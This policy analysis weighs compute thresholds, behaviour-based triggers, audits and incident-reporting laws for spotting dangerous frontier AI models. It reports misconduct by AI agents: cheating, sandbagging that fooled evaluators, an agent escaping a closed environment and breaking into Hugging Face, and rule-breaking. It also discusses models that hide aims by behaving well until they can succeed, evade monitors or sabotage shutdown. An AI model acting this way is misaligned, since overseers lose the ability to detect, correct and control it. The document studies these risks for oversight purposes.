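Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated 78.5 times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra. If both did the same number of tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra would cause more damage only if its average episode of cheating were more than 78.5 times as harmful. That is unlikely when an agent is tidying up files, but quite possible when it can break into a well-defended network. This part of the argument favours thresholds, because capability affects how much harm each act of misconduct does, even if it does not predict how often misconduct occurs.

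The five models in AISI's study were all frontier models, so they very probably exceeded 10^25 FLOP, and all five used methods that their developers would presumably not accept. If a model counts as misaligned after one forbidden shortcut, then nearly every notice concerns a misaligned model, and officials learn nothing from the notice that they couldn't have assumed. It is harder, and more useful, to find the few models, if any, whose misalignment could lead to a catastrophe.

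### An illustration with 100 models

Suppose 100 models are above a threshold and two of them are dangerously misaligned, meaning they can cause a catastrophe and would try to if they had the chance. All numbers in this illustration are invented.

The threshold flags all 100 models, so 2% of its flags are right. Now suppose that auditors examine every one of the 100. Their audit catches 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the others. On average it flags

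0.8 × 2 + 0.1 × 98 = 1.6 + 9.8 = 11.4 models,

and 1.6 of those 11.4, or 14%, are really dangerous. The officials have far fewer models to worry about, but on average they have lost track of 0.4 of a dangerous model that the threshold had flagged.

Dangerous models are eight times as likely as harmless ones to fail the audit (80% against 10%), so a failed audit multiplies the odds that a model is dangerous by eight, from 2:98 to 16:98. All 100 models above the line crossed the threshold, whether dangerous or harmless, so the equivalent ratio for the threshold is one, and a notice doesn't help officials tell which of them are dangerous.

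Now suppose one of the two dangerous models needed unusually little compute and is therefore below the threshold, leaving one dangerous model among the 100 above it.

| Method | Models flagged | Flags that are right | Dangerous models missed, out of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold, with both dangerous models above the line | 100 | 2% | 0 |
| Audit of those 100 | 11.4 | 14% | 0.4 |
| Threshold, with one dangerous model below the line | 100 | 1% | 1 |
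| Audit of those 100 | 10.7 | 7% | 1.2 |

The threshold now misses half the dangerous models. If auditors examine only the models that developers have notified the government about, improving the audit cannot catch the ones the threshold missed.

Audits may catch fewer than 80% of dangerous models. The skilled evaluators in the sandbagging experiment at first suspected ordinary models more often than underperforming ones, and an audit like that would be worse than choosing at random which of the 100 models to investigate. The share of dangerous models is even less certain and could be zero or well above 2%. If it were zero, every flag would be false whichever method officials used.

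### A model that behaves well until it can succeed

Behaviour triggers have a weakness that better monitoring would only partly fix. Suppose training gives a model an aim that its developer would not accept, and the model is capable enough to predict that its developer will retrain it if it misbehaves. The model is then more likely to achieve that aim if it behaves well until it is in a position to succeed. Until then it does nothing forbidden, so neither a behaviour trigger nor a harm trigger would prompt a report.

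A compute threshold fires all the same, although a capability threshold may not if the model hides its skills as well as its aims.

The sources take this possibility seriously, but none claims to have found such a model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe misalignment is "very unlikely" to run through all of a model's behaviour without the company knowing. Its evidence is the company's experience with earlier models, an analysis of how the current ones were trained, and tests of their alignment. The report also lists several ways it could be wrong. For instance, models may have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes, their capabilities and tendencies may change suddenly as they grow, or they may recognise tests more often than the company thinks.

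METR (2026) had already raised the last of these points in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It warned that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the alignment assessment's results. It noted some minor misaligned behaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there might be more. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. That evidence does not exist for an unreleased model. It would also do little to rule out a model that was waiting to misbehave, because such a model would behave well for weeks too.

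In the illustration, if both dangerous models behaved perfectly during the audit, they would fail it no more often than harmless models. On average, the audit would flag ten models and 2% of those flags would be correct, so officials would know no more than they did from the notices.

But a notice would not expose the waiting model either. Its developer would send Brussels the same two-digit compute figure as the developer of a well-behaved model of the same size. If an official then asked about past misbehaviour, the developer would honestly answer that there had been none.

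The notice is still useful even though this reply is correct. Without knowing a model's aims, officials can ask how the company would contain it, who is able to stop it, what it can reach, and whether anyone has investigated its reasoning in tests. Anthropic's own report gives them a reason to ask, because it describes catastrophic harm from known misalignment as "likely to be mitigated", but harm from unknown misalignment that runs through all of a model's behaviour as only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated.

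The argument from concealment also has a weakness, because officials who treat good behaviour as a possible disguise can never be satisfied by it and have no basis for worrying about one model more than another. Most of the misconduct researchers found in 2026 was not well hidden. Agents posted on a public wiki, and GPT-5.6 Sol stated its objections before breaking the rules. Good behaviour is therefore still evidence that a model is safe, because many misaligned models would fail to keep it up.

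The fact that a model has not met a behaviour trigger is less reassuring when the model is more capable. A weak model that behaves well in every test probably has no elaborate plan to deceive anyone, since it could not carry one out. A model that can plan over weeks, recognise a test and predict how its developer will react might behave just as well in order to deceive its developer. This weakening of the evidence seems to be the closest link between capability and misalignment.

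### What a notice is evidence of

Suppose the illustration also includes 1,000 smaller models, all below the line, and that 20 of them are misaligned but too weak to cause a catastrophe. Both dangerous models are still above the line. The rate of misalignment is then 2% on each side, so a model is no more likely to be misaligned if its developer has sent a notice. But it is more likely to be *dangerously* misaligned. The chance is 2 in 1,100, or about 0.2%, for a model picked at random, and 2% for one whose developer has sent a notice. This elevenfold increase comes entirely from learning that the model is powerful.

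The real increase would be smaller if capable models sometimes fell below the threshold, and it would change if larger models were more or less likely to be misaligned than smaller ones. Nobody has measured the relation between size and misalignment well. Gray Swan's results cover 20 models and one kind of misconduct, and they do not separate the effect of size from that of a company's training methods.

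A notice that a developer sends before training begins is evidence only that the company has the chips to build a large model, intends to build one, and was willing to tell the authorities. A notice based on a test gives evidence of what the model can do. If anything, a high score on a dangerous skill is slight evidence that the model was not hiding that skill, though it may still be hiding what it would use the skill for.

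A missing notice is harder to interpret. The model may be too weak to matter, or its developer may have trained it efficiently, kept it in-house or miscounted. The threshold doesn't measure safety, so officials can't infer from a missing notice that a model is safe.

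## How can the triggers be combined?

Officials can use threshold notices to identify powerful models and incident reports to learn what a model has done. Several proposals combine the two, using a threshold for one purpose and conduct for another.

### A threshold that opens an examination

In one design, a developer whose model crosses the threshold must let someone examine it. The threshold determines which models get closer scrutiny, not whether they are safe. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Every developer above a compute threshold would have to take part before selling its model. Executive Order 14409 also uses a threshold to select models for scrutiny, but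 participation is voluntary.

If crossing the threshold leads to an examination, the examiner can ask about what the notice leaves out, such as whether the model deceives its testers and who can shut it down. False alarms also do less harm than they would if crossing led to a ban, since most developers would lose only some time. But the examiner never sees dangerous models that stay below the threshold, and may misjudge those that cross it.

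Officials could also use reported capabilities to decide which models to examine. A House bill of 25 June 2026 would require frontier developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Such a report would be a better reason to examine a model than its size, but it would come later, because somebody has to test the model first.

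### A threshold above which harmless misbehaviour counts

A threshold can also determine whether a developer must report harmless misbehaviour or may deal with it privately. Reporting is required only if the model is above the threshold. The reasoning is that an escape by a model that can break into networks is worth knowing about even if it hurt nobody. Two bills introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), take this approach.

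The FRONTIER Act borrows the states' list of critical safety incidents, but it counts loss of control and stolen or altered weights even if no one is killed or injured. Arnold and Llerena recommended this change the same month. They argue that a law can cover a wide range of events if each report is short, but should define events narrowly if it requires more demanding disclosures. The AI Kill Switch Act has its own list.

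| Event, with nobody hurt | California, New York and Illinois | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer loses control of a model | No duty | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days |
| Model copies its own weights without permission | Only if the deception category applies | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days |
| Model hides its actions from monitoring | Only if this demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Same condition as the states, unless it also counts as loss of control | Report within 15 days |
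| Model sabotages an order to shut down | No duty, unless the deception category applies | Probably a report, as loss of control | Report within 15 days |

The late-May escape at OpenAI shows what the change could achieve. If the model exceeded the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10^26 operations, and if reaching the internet counted as loss of control, a report would have been due by about 3 June, more than five weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face. Whether reaching the internet would count is uncertain because the bill does not define loss of control.

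The AI Kill Switch Act might not have covered the break-in itself, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of hacking skill, and the bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so officials could argue that an agent on the open internet no longer qualifies. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could still have argued that it did not have to report the attack.

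Outside tests, the same bill may cover too much. Its definition of a "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case where a system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, which is close to a definition of misalignment. If a company's agents carried out a million tasks a day and pursued an unintended goal in one of every 100,000, the company would have to file ten reports a day, mostly about trivial shortcuts. A workable trigger would cover only behaviour above a minimum level of seriousness, such as leaving a closed environment or disabling a monitor.

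The bills also have trouble keeping their thresholds at the right level. The AI Kill Switch Act covers systems whose training and development used more than $100 million of computing power at cloud prices. Assuming an hour on an Nvidia H100 costs $2.50, that would buy 40 million hours, or about 7 × 10^25 FLOP at the speed the European Commission assumes. At half the price, it would buy 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. In compute terms, the threshold would rise as chips became cheaper, although better training methods are a reason to lower it. The Secretary of Homeland Security could correct this when updating the definitions each year. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could raise the compute threshold but not lower it.

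### Reports that fall due whether or not anything happens

A company that must report on its strongest internal models every quarter has less to gain from not looking for misbehaviour, because it has to account for what it checked. Arnold and Llerena favour periodic reports and, citing evaluators such as METR, say that such reports save time and reduce the pressure on companies to rush an assessment just before a release.

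Companies that report on a schedule still have an incentive to avoid bad news unless the law also sets minimum standards for the assessment. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, large developers in Illinois must send a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another agreed schedule. A company that had made no assessment could say it had nothing to summarise. A better rule would list the tests and log reviews that every report must cover, and require the company to state which it had not done.

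Scheduled reports can also arrive too late. If a company files on the last day of each quarter, officials learn of an event about six weeks after it happens, on average. They would have learned of the May escape on 30 June, about ten days before the attack on Hugging Face. If the company had another month to prepare its filing, as is common in other kinds of reporting, officials would have heard at the end of July, after the public did.

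Urgent and scheduled reports suit different events. A developer could report an agent's escape within 72 hours, and report minor rule-breaking in a quarterly count alongside the total number of agent runs. Officials would then learn how often agents access the internet without permission but cause no harm.

### Duties that follow the company

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in 2025 that the law place duties on the company instead of the model. This would close several gaps in the compute count. A company that distils a small model from a large unreleased one would have to account for both, and officials would not need to decide whether a retrained version is a new model. It would also fit the evidence that cheating rates vary considerably between developers, since a company's training methods and monitoring affect all its models.

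The state laws only partly follow this idea, because a company's revenue matters only once the company has trained a model above the compute threshold. A company with $10 billion in revenue has no obligations under these laws if its largest model took 9 × 10^25 operations to train.

Revenue is also a poor guide to which companies are building powerful models, because a company can train models for years on investors' money. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, criticised an earlier draft bill for this reason. It says the problem is now fixed, because any developer above the compute threshold would have to report incidents, whatever its revenue.

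This fix is only partial because the FRONTIER Act counts a company as a "large" developer only if it has both $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years. A laboratory that spent $5 billion but had no revenue would not have to submit quarterly summaries, register or undergo audits. If it never released a model, it would only have to report incidents. A test based on spending alone would cover such a laboratory.

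Company-based duties have the opposite weakness to compute thresholds. They cover a rich company's harmless models but miss a small company that builds a dangerous model cheaply. A law could use both tests and apply to any developer that meets either.

### Annual audits in Illinois

From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Morrison Foerster describe Illinois as the first state to do so. The auditor must have proven competence in frontier-model safety, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. A company that fails to obtain an audit faces the same penalties as one that fails to report an incident, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

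The auditor checks whether the company follows its own published safety framework, including its procedures for identifying incidents. This addresses a weakness of behaviour triggers, which depend on what happens inside the company after an alert. An auditor at OpenAI could have asked why staff let the evaluation continue after the alert of 27 June. But a company with a vague framework can pass easily, because the auditor does not have to judge whether the framework is good enough or whether a model is misaligned. The company also keeps the full audit report and sends the state only a redacted copy.

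The FRONTIER Act would add a stricter check for "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. *Congress moves at tech pace* estimates that there are roughly five. A verifier licensed by the Commerce Department would judge whether each company's precautions were adequate and report to the company and the department at the same time, at least every six months. The verifier could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the fault and the company had not fixed it. This would give verifiers a reason to be strict, although each company would hire its own.

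Verifiers would judge precautions acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is loose, because two honest verifiers could disagree widely about both the benefits and the risk.

### One model from planning to review

Suppose a law combined these parts for every model above 10^25 FLOP. The company from the earlier example estimates on 1 March that its model will need 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, and trains it from 1 to 24 April. Its engineers start using the model for real work on 15 May. On 10 June a monitor shows that an agent has reached the internet from a closed environment, without hurting anyone.

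| Deadline | Reason | What officials receive |
|---|---|---|
| 15 March | Two weeks after the estimate | Expected compute, training dates and the person responsible for containing the model |
| 8 May | A week before internal use | Results of tests for hacking, AI research and deception, with the time and tools the testers had |
| 13 June | 72 hours after the escape came to light | A few lines on what happened and whether the route is closed |
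| 10 July | 30 days after the escape came to light | A full account, with logs |
| 15 November | Six months after internal use began | Counts of incidents and agent runs, changes to the model and new test results |

The June report is more useful to officials because they already know whom to call and, from the May results, whether the agent could break into a well-defended network. If it could, they have a good reason to ask the company to stop similar runs until it closes the route.

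Officials may not be able to order a pause after an early report. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development or internal use, at first for up to 45 days, but only on finding an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. A single harmless escape by a model would probably not qualify. A law that requires early reports should also give officials a modest power suited to early evidence, such as ordering a developer to pause the experiment concerned for a few days.

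The November review covers the company's changes to the model since May. Without it, officials might rely on test results from before the model changed substantially. If the new tests show little change and the logs show no problems, the company could move to yearly reviews. Officials should be slower to relax the schedule for a very capable model, which might be behaving well just to pass the reviews.

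The design still has gaps. If the company had trained on 15 trillion tokens and used only 9 × 10^24 FLOP, none of these deadlines would have applied unless it also had duties as a company. If the agent had hidden its escape from the monitor, officials would not have been told in June, and the best remaining chance of discovering it would have been an auditor reading the logs before November.

### Costs, secrecy and unread reports

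Small developers may object that they cannot afford these requirements. This objection is weak for the notice, which needs a figure the company has already worked out, but stronger for tests and audits. Smaller companies will cross the 10^25 FLOP threshold as training at that scale becomes routine. A reasonable answer, based on the FRONTIER Act's tiers, is to require incident reports from every developer above the compute threshold but make only the biggest spenders pay for outside examiners. A small company with a dangerous model would then get less scrutiny, so officials would need the power to order a test when they have specific grounds for concern.

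Companies also worry that reporting will expose their secrets. A compute figure reveals something about a company's plans, and an incident report may describe an unfixed security flaw. The FRONTIER Act would restrict incident reports to officials who need to see them, but state attorneys general could opt in to receive copies, which would increase the risk of leaks. Under the bill, a developer that gave a model to partners in confidence for security reasons, as Anthropic did with Mythos, could delay publishing its safety report if it sent the report to the Commerce Department first.

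Too much secrecy would waste the information. Arnold and Llerena criticise state laws that restrict sharing, because a state agency may have neither the expertise nor the authority to act on what it learns. They point out that Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act lets European authorities share information with countries that have signed confidentiality agreements. If Australia had such an agreement and OpenAI had reported the Medicare breach to the AI Office, the office could have warned the Australian government.

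How broadly the law defines an incident will mostly determine whether officials have time to read the reports. Suppose 50 models a year cross the threshold, and an official needs one day for each notice, 20 for each set of test results, ten for each six-month review and two for each of 200 incident reports. The work would take 1,950 working days a year, or about nine full-time staff. With 3,650 incident reports, as in the example of an overly broad gate, the office would need about 40 staff. The AI Office's safety unit already has more than 40 people, but they have other work, and a state emergency agency is unlikely to have even nine specialists in frontier AI.

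Illinois will charge large developers for its agency's administrative costs, and the FRONTIER Act would impose registration fees. Governments could also use outside experts. The Federation of American Scientists concedes that outside assessors would add time and expense to the US hacking review, but considers this manageable because the research centres it has in mind already have defence contracts, secure buildings and technical staff.

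Even well-staffed offices may file notices and forget them. The FRONTIER Act would require officials to review every incident report from a developer, but it wouldn't require them to act. A firmer rule would require a next step after each notice, such as a meeting within 30 days at which the company explains how it will contain the model. The meeting would take both sides an afternoon, and officials would have to record why they were satisfied.

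### Where the federal bills stand

None of the federal bills appears to have become law by early December 2026. The House referred the FRONTIER Act, which has sponsors from both parties, to the Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending there. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the sponsors, pressed for the committee to take it up in September and wanted to add rules on containing models after the Hugging Face break-in (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of those eleven bills had reached the House floor.

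The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Lieu and Moran, also has support from both parties. Rep. Lieu's office says the bill includes reporting and record-keeping rules "so we actually learn from failures". Senator John Kennedy planned a separate bill on shutdown mechanisms in September, but senators from both parties expected no AI legislation to advance (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Senator Mark Warner said Congress never acts "until we have a holy heck moment". Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

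The FRONTIER Act would also bar states from imposing their own rules on frontier developers' transparency, audits and incident reports. Rep. Trahan's office says the targets are the California, New York and Illinois laws. Developers would get a single set of rules with a broader definition of an incident. Illinois would lose its own audit requirement, but the bill would require similar audits nationally.

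Meanwhile, the White House has begun to build a reporting system without Congress. According to Hoefer, its new Super Intelligence Force said in October that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for this. NIST, the NSA and CISA then published voluntary practices for handling incidents. Despite the word "must", a developer that did not disclose an incident would not clearly be breaking any federal law on AI.
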